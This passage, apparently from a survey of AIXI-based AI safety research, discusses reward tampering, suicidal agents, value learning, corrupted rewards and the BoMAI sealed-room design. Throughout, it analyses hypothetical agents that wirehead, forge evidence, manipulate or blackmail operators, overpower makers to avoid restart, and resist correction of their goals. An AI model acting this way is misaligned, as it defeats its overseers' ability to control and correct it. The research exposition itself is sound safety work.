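For AIXI, the changed output would be a prediction about reward. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8, and the simulated beings want AIXI to do something else that earns 0.7. Their program predicts a reward of 0 for honest work, while AIXI's other programs predict the usual 0.8. If the beings' program has a probability of more than 1 in 8, AIXI does what the beings want, which neither the designer nor the teachers would have chosen.

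Whether the program could have that much probability depends on its length. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* compares an honest description of the world with a hostile one. The honest description must specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the location of the agent's sensors, while the hostile one must specify the simulators' universe and the location of one simulation within it. Wei Dai argues that the two could be about equally long if both universes have the same laws. The simulators might also run a trillion simulations, which together would make up for about 40 extra bits in the description of each.

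The sceptic changed his mind partly because the universal prior does not assume that anything in the world is running it. Under the prior, the observations could come from anywhere, even the middle of a star. A true description of them therefore needs bits to pick out an inhabited planet and a robot, while a description in which they come from simulators who care only about decision-makers can leave out much of this information.

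The argument faces several objections. The simulated beings cannot see what the program prints, so they would have to guess which cells matter. They could write their message in many places at once, but it would reach AIXI only under programs that read one of those places. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a blogger objects that the beings would also have to understand the prior well enough to control it, with less computing power than it takes to use it. A commenter there replies that such gaps are common, because different algorithms often need very different amounts of computing power to solve the same problem.

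The former sceptic adds further conditions. The simulators' universe has to be simple, intelligent life has to evolve there fairly early, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about universes they can never visit. They also need enormous computing power and may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against them, though Dai thinks they could keep starting new simulations from the latest state.

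A commenter on that post suggests that an agent could refuse on principle to give in to threats, so that nobody would gain by simulating it. AIXI can't do this, because it has no way to tell a threat from any other fact about its environment and acts on whatever its programs predict.

The former sceptic guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems sensible, but nobody has worked out the lengths of the programs, and an error of 10 bits in those lengths changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000.

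### Death as missing probability

AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because its prior includes programs that reproduce the history so far and then never print another percept. For example, if only two percepts are possible and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.1 is missing.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. AIXI's formula multiplies each reward by its probability, so the missing 0.1 adds nothing to the total. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 for ever, although the formula specifies no reward for death.

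Ordinarily, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because every plan gains or loses the same amount. But here the constant does not reach the reward for death, which stays at 0. Suppose AIXI can work for 10 more cycles at 0.3 each or take an action that certainly kills it, and the designer then subtracts 1 from every reward:

| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
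| Work for 10 cycles | 3 | −7 |
| Die now | 0 | 0 |

AIXI works with the usual reward range, but shifting the range so that all rewards are negative makes it prefer to die. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that already knows its environment. Such an agent seeks certain immediate death if all rewards are negative, and avoids it if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value.

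AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can never learn from its own death. Suppose every cycle carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI starts with even odds between the hypothesis that this risk exists and an otherwise identical hypothesis without it. Each cycle AIXI survives multiplies the odds on the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 50 cycles, AIXI gives that hypothesis a probability of only about 0.5%, although the risk is still 10% per cycle.

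This applies only to risks that AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, if it has always avoided a cliff, it may still believe that the cliff would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that missing probability has much to do with death, because a program that stops printing may just have no further predictions to output. They suggest treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next, and the version they study assumes the worst continuation the reward range allows.

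The two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each reward counts for half as much as the one before. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, because this environment has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

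On the ignorance reading, the preference for death in the table also disappears. After the shift, the worst reward is −1, so an action that leaves AIXI with no predictions for 10 cycles is worth −10. Working is worth −7, so it remains the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. But a designer who wants to control AIXI's attitude to death through the reward range has to define AIXI so that missing probability counts as 0.

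### An agent that prefers to stop

Martin and colleagues propose using negative rewards as a safety device. While an agent with rewards below zero is too weak to end its own existence, it works well to keep its rewards close to zero. Once it is capable enough to destroy itself, it does so instead of becoming more capable. Unlike most tripwires, this one doesn't need anyone to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent may find a way round, because the agent has an incentive to trigger it.

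Suppose 100 cycles remain, and good work earns −0.2 per cycle while bad work earns −1. Doing good work in every remaining cycle is then worth −20. If the agent tries to destroy itself and fails, its teachers give it −1 in every remaining cycle, so an attempt is worth −100 times the chance of failure. The agent does good work until it thinks an attempt has more than an 80% chance of success.

An agent that seizes its reward channel will prefer death only if the highest possible reward is below zero. If the maximum is 0, the agent can give itself 0 forever, which is worth the same as death, so it has no reason to die. If the maximum is −0.1, 1,000 cycles of wireheading at that maximum are worth −100, while death is still worth 0. The agent would therefore try to die, unlike Ring and Orseau's wireheading agent, which tried to survive.

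The device depends on whether the agent can destroy itself, which is different from whether it is dangerous. A robot that can roll down the stairs may destroy itself long before it has done anything useful. If its makers make self-destruction harder, they give it a reason to acquire more power. It might also frighten people into switching it off. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

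The blog post *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?* raises a different objection. People build an agent to get work done, so they may prevent it from stopping or start it again. A sufficiently intelligent agent might overpower them first so that nobody could force it to go on existing.

Whether it would do so depends on how likely people are to bring it back. In the example, the agent can stop at once but expects a 30% chance that its makers will immediately restart it with its history intact and put it back to work. Stopping is then worth 0.3 × −20, or −6. It can also spend 10 cycles preparing to overpower them, getting −0.2 in each, and then stop for good if it wins. If it loses, it gets −1 in each of the remaining 90 cycles. This plan is worth −6.5 if the chance of winning is 95%, so the agent stops at once, but −2.9 if the chance is 99%, so it attacks.

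If the makers could convince the agent that they would never restart it, stopping would be worth 0 and it would have no reason to fight. The machine would then shut itself down permanently as soon as it could. The blogger doubts that such a machine could compete with the best commercial systems, and points out that it would not stop anyone else from building an agent that prefers to keep running.

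## Replacing the reward with another objective

AIXI's formula still adds up rewards if only its teachers, prior or reward range are changed. A more direct repair is to keep its way of learning and planning but replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which scores histories or states of the world. This function can give a low score to a history in which the agent forged its reward, however high the forged reward is.

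Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does not use rewards, but its score has nothing to do with people. Other researchers have looked for a score that reflects what people want.

### Learning which utility function is right

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed the value learner, an agent that starts out unsure of its own utility function. It has a set of candidate functions and a rule that gives the probability of each one after any history. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent looks through every possible future and weights each candidate by the probability it would have if that future came about. In simplified notation, it chooses

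$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history, *P*(*h* | *a*) is its probability if the agent takes action *a*, and each *U* is a candidate utility function.

The post's example is a drone that brings you a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and checking where you are subtracts 0.1. Flying straight home has an expected score of 0.5, and checking first has an expected score of 0.9. The drone chooses to check only because it scores each future using the information it would have by then. If it used its current 50/50 beliefs instead, either destination would still score 0.5 after checking, so checking first would score only 0.4.

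The weak point is the drone's rule for evidence. Suppose checking doesn't lower the score, but your workplace is so far away that a correct delivery there scores only 0.6. The expected score from an honest check is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the drone can forge a message from you saying "I'm at home", and its rule is to treat every message as true, it expects a score of 1 from forging. The drone forges the message and flies to your home, even though you may be at work. Under a better rule, a forged message would not count as evidence, so the drone would expect only 0.5 from flying home and would check honestly.

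Dewey left this rule to the designer, who must decide what every possible history reveals about people's wishes, including histories the agent has tampered with.

### Scoring a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that the agent should calculate utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. For example, he judges the happiness of his dogs, who are out of sight, from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Looking at a photograph of happy dogs would not make them happier.

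Hibbard's agent first spends a training period looking for the single program *q* that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs. It then matches the designer's description of the goal, which might include text and pictures, to some part of that program. From then on, it scores histories by

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where *z* is a possible record of the program's internal states. The agent cannot observe these states directly, so it averages over the possibilities.

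In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable works like a switch that keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next position correctly. It can read the switch through a sensor, but it also has a delusion box that can overwrite the reading. If it leaves the box off, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, an average of 0.875. The agent chooses this option because keeping the box on would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5.

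Hibbard gives two such examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. Both examples depend on chance events that make continued observation useful. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the model would gain nothing from either further observation or fake readings.

Matching the description to the agent's model is the harder problem. Hibbard suggests a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to find John Smith and his health in its model, which is a program that no person wrote. Hibbard accepts that the description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

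Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* also proposes a way to fill in the utility function. One agent watches people and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. Its only action is to report this model. Separate AI systems, which Hibbard assumes are safe and about as intelligent as people, talk to people on its behalf. He proves that the agent can do no better than report accurately, because the history it has to explain has already happened.

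Another agent then uses the model to act, scoring possible futures by asking the modelled people to rate them from 0 to 1. It asks them as they were when the agent was created, and lets them explore a simulation of each future before they rate it. If it asked them as they would be in each future, it could get higher ratings by making them easier to please, a flaw Hibbard had found in his 2001 plan.

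Suppose an ordinary good future is rated 0.7. In another future, the agent has altered everyone's brain so they are always content. The altered people would rate that future 1, but their original selves might rate it 0.1, so the agent leaves their brains alone. The agent also counts only the people who were alive at the start, which removes any incentive to create new people who are easily pleased.

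This answers the objection about manipulation, but it requires safe AI systems of human ability before the main agent exists, and models of people good enough to judge a world those people have never lived in. Any error in the model of a person becomes an error in the agent's goal.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Rewards are easier to give than utility functions are to write. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore kept the reward but used it as evidence about a true utility function that the agent never sees. Their agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* predicts which states and rewards the agent will actually get, and *C* says which utility function people probably have in mind. The value of an action is

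$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

The agent predicts a state *s* and a reward *r*, works out what that reward would imply about the utility function *u*, and uses the result to score the state.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, on its own, this leaves the agent equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser. A reward of 1 rules out every utility function that does not assign the current state a value of 1. All the remaining functions assign it 1, so the state's expected utility always equals the reward.

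Their example is a chess-playing agent that can either stay in a neutral position or lose. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing scores −1, and 1/3 to an odd one on which losing scores 1. The neutral position scores 0 on both. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward at 1, it treats that reward as proof that people wanted it to lose, so it values the plan at 1.

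To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions after which *B* and *C* predict the same rewards. After a loss, *C* gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3. If the agent has fixed the signal at 1, *B* gives it a probability of 1. The two disagree, so the rule forbids the plan. They prove that, with only the permitted actions left, the agent scores states by its existing beliefs about the utility function:

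| | Losing is bad (2/3) | Losing is good (1/3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose | −1 | 1 | −1/3 |

The agent no longer has a reason to lose, and its designers do not have to list the ways it could tamper with its reward. It can still learn from rewards that have not been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing the milk should change your belief about whether there is any inside, but deciding to open the door should not.

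They also ran a small simulation with 10 candidate utility functions and 20 states, in which the agent could leave its reward unchanged, reverse it, or fix it at −3 or 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always fixed it at 3. The restricted agent worked out *C* from two states it knew to be honest. Under most settings, its rule then permitted only honest states.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, whereas AIXI acts over a whole lifetime. It also requires *B* and *C* to agree exactly whenever the reward has not been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter suggest that two universal priors might agree closely enough, but leave this open. If the priors differ slightly, a strict rule could forbid actions that involve no tampering, while a looser one might permit some that do.

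The candidate utility functions may also include one that sets utility equal to the reward signal. This function fits every reward the agent could receive, whether genuine or tampered with, so no reward can rule it out. If its prior probability is high enough, the agent will still wirehead.

### Why no agent can always recognise a false reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well any agent could cope with false rewards. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The corruption might come from a software bug, a mistaken supervisor or the agent's own tampering. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start.

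One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. At least two worlds fit these observations:

| | Shower | Baking |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 0.6 |
| True reward if nothing is corrupt | 1 | 0.6 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0 | 0.4 |

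In the mirror world, each true reward is 1 minus the true reward in the honest world. Corruption makes the two worlds look the same to the robot, so it must behave the same way in both. Over 100 steps, always showering loses nothing in the honest world and 40 units of reward in the mirror world, while always baking does the reverse. Splitting the time evenly loses 20 units in each, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

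The general theorem works the same way. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. More intelligence does not help, because the observations do not distinguish the two worlds.

Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary, but a natural one is too weak. Everitt and colleagues considered worlds with at most two corrupt states, many good states and no traps. Even there, an agent that uses reward only as evidence can do almost as badly as one that maximises the observed reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, either can lose 0.9 units per step. After exploring, the evidence-based agent settles on the state whose observed reward looks best to it, and it cannot check whether that state is corrupt.

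### Checking rewards from elsewhere

The robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, which is where its sensor fails. If it could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time, the broken sensor would not affect the answer.

Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts what it hears there:

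| | Report from state 1 | Report from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | The states are worth 0 and 1 | The states are worth 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both reports would have to be corrupt for the answer to be wrong, and the agent knows that this is impossible.

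If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state by getting information about it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough, because at least three of them are correct and form a majority. The safe state might be the laboratory, where a supervisor can carefully evaluate situations the agent has met elsewhere. Stories could also help, since people can tell stories almost anywhere and about almost anything. Learning from a person who acts alongside the agent is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

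This improves on a single reward signal, but the majority vote works only if most of the sources are accurate. It deals well with a faulty sensor in one room but does not help if the supervisor is mistaken everywhere, or if the agent can tamper with every source at once. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption in each state is fixed and leave open what happens if the agent can change it, which is the most important case for an agent as capable as AIXI.

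### Choosing at random among good options

If the agent has only one source of reward, it can reduce the risk by not aiming for the highest reward. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above some cut-off, and picks one at random. Everitt and colleagues take this idea from Jessica Taylor.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and good rewards are common enough that at least 32 states pass a reward cut-off of about 0.97. A maximiser goes to the corrupt state if that state shows the highest reward. The quantilising agent picks at random from the states that pass, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one and can expect a true reward of at least 0.94 per step.

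Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, Q-learning, an ordinary learning algorithm, stayed on the false tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a cut-off of 0.8 averaged 0.77. With only one good tile, the same agent averaged 0.05, though a lower cut-off raised this to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs.

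The method therefore works best when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues think wireheading may meet this condition, because it may take an unusual and deliberate series of actions. But their agent has to visit every state before it chooses, which is safe only in a world without traps. In the real world, some states would be fatal to the agent or to other people.

### AIXI with any utility function

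Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with almost any function of the history, partly because a utility function that users can specify might help make AI safe. Dewey's value learner fits this scheme because its weighted mixture of candidate utility functions gives each history a single score.

They require the function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the score only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best plan. Suppose the agent scores only once, when it first presses a button, and pressing at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step always increases the score, but an agent that never presses scores nothing.

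Here too, it matters whether missing probability is read as death or as ignorance. If it means death, the designer has to assign a utility to every history that breaks off. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst by using the Choquet integral, which can compute an average even when the probabilities do not add up to 1. It adds up the expected score in layers, weighting each layer only by the probability that the agent is guaranteed to reach it.

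Suppose the score is the number of trees the agent will have planted by the end, and it has already planted 2. AIXI gives a probability of 0.6 to a total of 10 and 0.3 to a total of 4, and the other 0.1 is missing:

| Layer | Probability of reaching it for sure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Trees 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Trees 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Trees 5 to 10 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | | 7.4 |

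The Choquet integral treats the missing 0.1 of probability as a case where the agent plants no more trees beyond the 2 already planted. If the designer instead gives death a score of 0, the plan is worth 7.2. Rescaling the other probabilities so that they sum to 1 gives 8. For ordinary rewards whose lowest value is 0, the Choquet integral gives the same value as AIXI's usual formula, because the worst continuation is a string of zeros.

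This lets a designer state many more goals, but each is still a function of actions and percepts. The agent has to count its trees through a camera, so it could fake the pictures, as with the finished bridge in Ring and Orseau's example. The history also records the agent's actions, so the designer could deny credit for faked pictures. But the designer would have to recognise the faking from motor commands, which is the same difficulty as in writing rules for a dogmatic prior.

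### What can a utility function attach to?

To score the trees themselves, the utility function has to use the contents of AIXI's hypotheses. But these hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and their parts aren't labelled as trees or people.

In an online discussion of AIXI, Yudkowsky said that programmers can make it optimise any feature of its sense data, but not "a quality of the external universe". A program that models the world for AIXI might represent it as atoms, quantum fields or "giant moving paperclips", and the programmers know only that the program ends by predicting the next percept. He suggested a simpler test case, in which an agent in a world like the Game of Life has the goal of making gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. He said nobody knew how to define such an agent, even with unlimited computing power, without fixing in advance how it represents the world.

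Suppose one program stores the grid cell by cell, and another stores the same world in scrambled form and computes only the cells the agent is about to see. The two make identical predictions, but a rule that counts gliders on a grid finds them only in the first program.

This could change what the agent does as well as lower the score. Suppose the scrambled program is true and the agent assigns it a probability of 99%, while assigning 1% to a readable program that describes a different world. The scrambled program scores 0 whatever the agent does, so only the readable one affects its choice. The agent would then plan for a world that it considers almost certainly unreal.

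Yudkowsky's critic replied that software developers routinely solve such problems. Google Maps has limited inputs and does not think as people do, yet it makes good predictions about real journeys and displays them in a form people understand. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a mind. He pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to interpret. He hoped to keep parts of a future AI understandable to its programmers, but expected this to be perhaps 30% of the whole project's difficulty.

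The problem is manageable when people choose the representation, as in the Google Maps example. The designers of a map program decide that it will contain roads and junctions, so they know where to find them. AIXI's designers don't choose a representation, because AIXI's strength comes from considering every computable one.

Hibbard's matching process is another reply. He argues that designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that an agent could recognise in whatever model it learns. This is plausible if the model is in a fairly readable language, but his worked examples have only three hidden variables. A recogniser for "John Smith is healthy" would also have to judge correctly every future the agent can imagine. If the recogniser accepted a convincing doll as John Smith, the agent might plan for a future with the doll instead, and the dispute about smiley faces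 would recur inside the agent's own model.

Everitt and Hutter face the same difficulty, because their candidate utility functions score states that may be unreadable. They tentatively suggest searching for the same small pattern everywhere in a state and adding up the results. This works only if the agent's representation is laid out somewhat like the real world, which AIXI's programs need not be. So the problem looks easier for an agent with a restricted kind of model, but nobody has solved it for AIXI.

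### Would the agent keep its utility function?

Even a good utility function is of little use if the agent replaces it with one that is easier to maximise. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess player that submits its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function always return 1.

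Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose 10 games remain, and it expects to win 7 of them if it keeps trying. If it makes the change, it will stop caring about chess and win only 1. Three kinds of agent would compare the options differently:

| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 7 | 10 |
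| Ignorant | By its current one, assuming it will play as before | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | By its current one, allowing for how it will play | 7 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it, so it might change it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because changing it would make the agent lose games that it still cares about winning. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic agent. Hibbard had already shown that an agent has at least one best plan that leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that essentially every best plan for a realistic agent does so.

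These proofs assume that the rest of the world cannot read or alter the agent's program. They also imply that the agent will keep its goal whether that goal is good or bad. A realistic agent whose goal is to maximise its reward signal still wireheads, since it can seize the signal without changing that goal.

The same reasoning creates a problem for agents that are supposed to learn their goals. Everitt and Hutter considered an agent that scores each step by its current best guess about the true utility function. Such an agent would try to stop learning, because its future self might pursue something it does not value now. Dewey's value learner avoids this by including future evidence in its score from the start, so learning serves its present goal. But its rule for interpreting evidence is then part of that goal. If the designers discover that the rule counts forged messages as genuine,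 the agent has a reason to stop them from correcting the rule.

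## Short episodes and human mentors

A designer can also keep the reward and limit the agent that pursues it. One way is to count rewards only over a short period, during which nothing the agent does can reach the outside world. Another is to let a mentor (a trusted person or policy) act in the agent's place when the agent is unsure what will happen.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence", or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI acts by displaying text on a screen. The operator reads the text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1.

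Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI maximises its reward for the current episode only. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and sets the reward for every remaining step to 0.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps and good answers earn 0.8 each, or 16 in total. BoMAI could instead use the first five steps to persuade the operator to go out and take control of the reward channel. It would then get at most 5, because the other 15 steps count as 0. By the time anyone outside can act for BoMAI, its rewards for the episode are final, and it gives no weight to later episodes.

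Cohen and his co-authors call BoMAI "unambitious" because power over the outside world is useless to it. This depends on both the room and the short episodes. With an internet connection, BoMAI might seize its reward channel within a single episode. With a long horizon, it might persuade the operator to carry out a plan that earns reward months later. The operator is there to judge work that no program can judge, such as a research plan, and is not a safety measure.

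BoMAI also has a mentor, a different person from the operator, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn from the mentor about the world and about the mentor's policy. The chance of a handover is this expected information multiplied by a constant, capped at 1. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the chance falls towards 0. When the mentor doesn't take over, BoMAI plans with its most probable hypothesis, whereas AIXI averages over all its hypotheses.

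Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as its mentor would, if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among its hypotheses. They expect it to do far better, because they doubt that anyone learns everything possible from their observations.

### The reward in the computer's memory

The argument for the room assumes that BoMAI's rewards are final once the episode ends. But the computer stores them in its memory, which somebody could alter later. BoMAI might therefore consider two hypotheses about what its reward is. On the operator hypothesis, it is the number the operator enters. On the tampering hypothesis, it is the number in the computer's memory, even if somebody changes that number after the episode.

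As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, just as the box and the camera did. If BoMAI plans with the tampering hypothesis, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that ends up changing the memory.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing the prior. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode, the program reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, using a limited amount of working space. Between episodes, it has unlimited space but can't output anything. A program for the operator hypothesis can simulate the outside world after the episode is over. A program for the tampering hypothesis needs the result of that simulation to output the episode's rewards, so it must work out in advance, within the limited space, what the operator will do outside.

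The prior multiplies a program's weight by *β*, a number between 0 and 1, for every unit of space the program uses during an episode. Suppose the operator hypothesis needs 1,000 units and the tampering hypothesis needs 1,020. If *β* is 1/2, the extra space makes the tampering hypothesis about a million times less likely. But if its program is 30 bits simpler, the hypothesis is about 1,000 times more likely overall. Lowering *β* to 1/4 makes it about 1,000 times less likely.

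A hypothesis is "benign" if, according to it, the rewards in an episode do not depend on anything that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause outside the room. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign hypothesis}\right] = 1$$

The theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign needs more space than the true one. This is plausible, since such a hypothesis has to model part of the outside world as well as the room. As a rough check, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median and measured its widest layer. This layer had between 8 and 24 units in the three simplest tasks, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two most complicated ones. They do not claim that this is conclusive.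 A better test would compare a task with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

### What "asymptotically" leaves open

The theorem implies that BoMAI is very likely to become unambitious at some point and stay that way, but nobody can say in which episode this happens or how small *β* has to be. Making *β* very small to be safe also penalises the true hypothesis, which needs space too. If it needs 1,000 units, lowering *β* from 1/2 to 1/4 divides its starting weight by a further 2^1000 relative to hypotheses that need almost no space. BoMAI then needs far more evidence before it settles on the true hypothesis, and the bound on how often the mentor has to take over becomes far weaker.

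Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the period before BoMAI becomes unambitious. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, since the mentor can demonstrate this. BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, so it should learn this about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside.

This seems right for plans to earn more reward after the door opens. It is less reassuring about the tampering hypothesis, which also predicts zero reward after the door opens unless someone alters the memory later.

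### What the room costs

Cohen and colleagues sketch a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. To type, the operator interrupts laser beams that shine through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. They think a large company could afford this, and the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

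The room's effect on the work is probably a bigger drawback than the room itself. The operator has to give the reward before anyone can test what BoMAI has produced. If BoMAI designs a drug, for example, no laboratory can try it until the episode is over. BoMAI is therefore rewarded for making the design convincing, and making it effective increases the reward only as far as the operator can tell whether the drug would work.

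Cohen and colleagues do not consider this failure dangerous, because people can discover the fault and try again. In the next episode, the operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own design, and studying the answer would make them better judges. Cohen and colleagues also describe a version with two agents in the room. One earns a reward if the operator answers "yes" to a question and the other if the operator answers "no", and both lose if the door opens early. Each agent then has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

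Trying again works if people notice a fault before it does much damage. BoMAI has no incentive either to design a drug that kills people ten years later or to avoid designing one. This indifference to the outside world is safer than an incentive to control it, but it falls short of Friendliness.

Blackmail is a more serious worry for Cohen and colleagues. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This works if the operator can stick to doing nothing, and if the threat doesn't rely on anything the operator would do anyway.

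### An agent that plans for the worst

A mentor can also restrain an agent that acts outside a sealed room. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that keeps only its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until they cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. It judges each plan by the remaining hypothesis that gives that plan the lowest value.

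Suppose the agent has a usual plan and a new one, and three hypotheses about the new one:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of usual plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new plan works well | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The new plan works badly | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The new plan is a disaster | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0 |

AIXI averages over all three hypotheses, gets 0.845 for the new plan and chooses it. An agent that covers 95% of the probability keeps only the top two, so it values the new plan at 0.5 and stays with the usual plan.

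In the example of the box and the camera, the same rule stops the agent from testing whether its reward follows the camera. AIXI ran this test because it expected to gain on average, but if the distal hypothesis is true, the test lowers the total from 800 to 799. The pessimistic agent judges the test by that outcome, so it keeps working. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument informally and say that it needs more rigour. Pessimism would not help if a smudge on the lens revealed the answer by accident.

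An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to learn from. At each step, the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to 0.

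Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the opening of a particular valve. The agent's hypotheses include a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until the valve opens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. The twin resembles Leike and Hutter's hell hypothesis, but the designer does not have to add it or even think of the valve. The agent can't rule out the twin while the valve stays shut. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the twin in its group, any plan that opens the valve has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses a different plan or lets the mentor act.

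The theorem covers any event that a program can recognise within certain limits of computing time and memory. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause such an event is at most the share of probability it ignores, divided by the twin's starting probability. If the twin starts at one in a million and the designer will accept a 1% chance of failure, the agent may ignore only one part in 100 million. In a world as complex as ours, the twin would start much lower than one in a million, although a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise its probability.

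### When the mentor completes what the agent began

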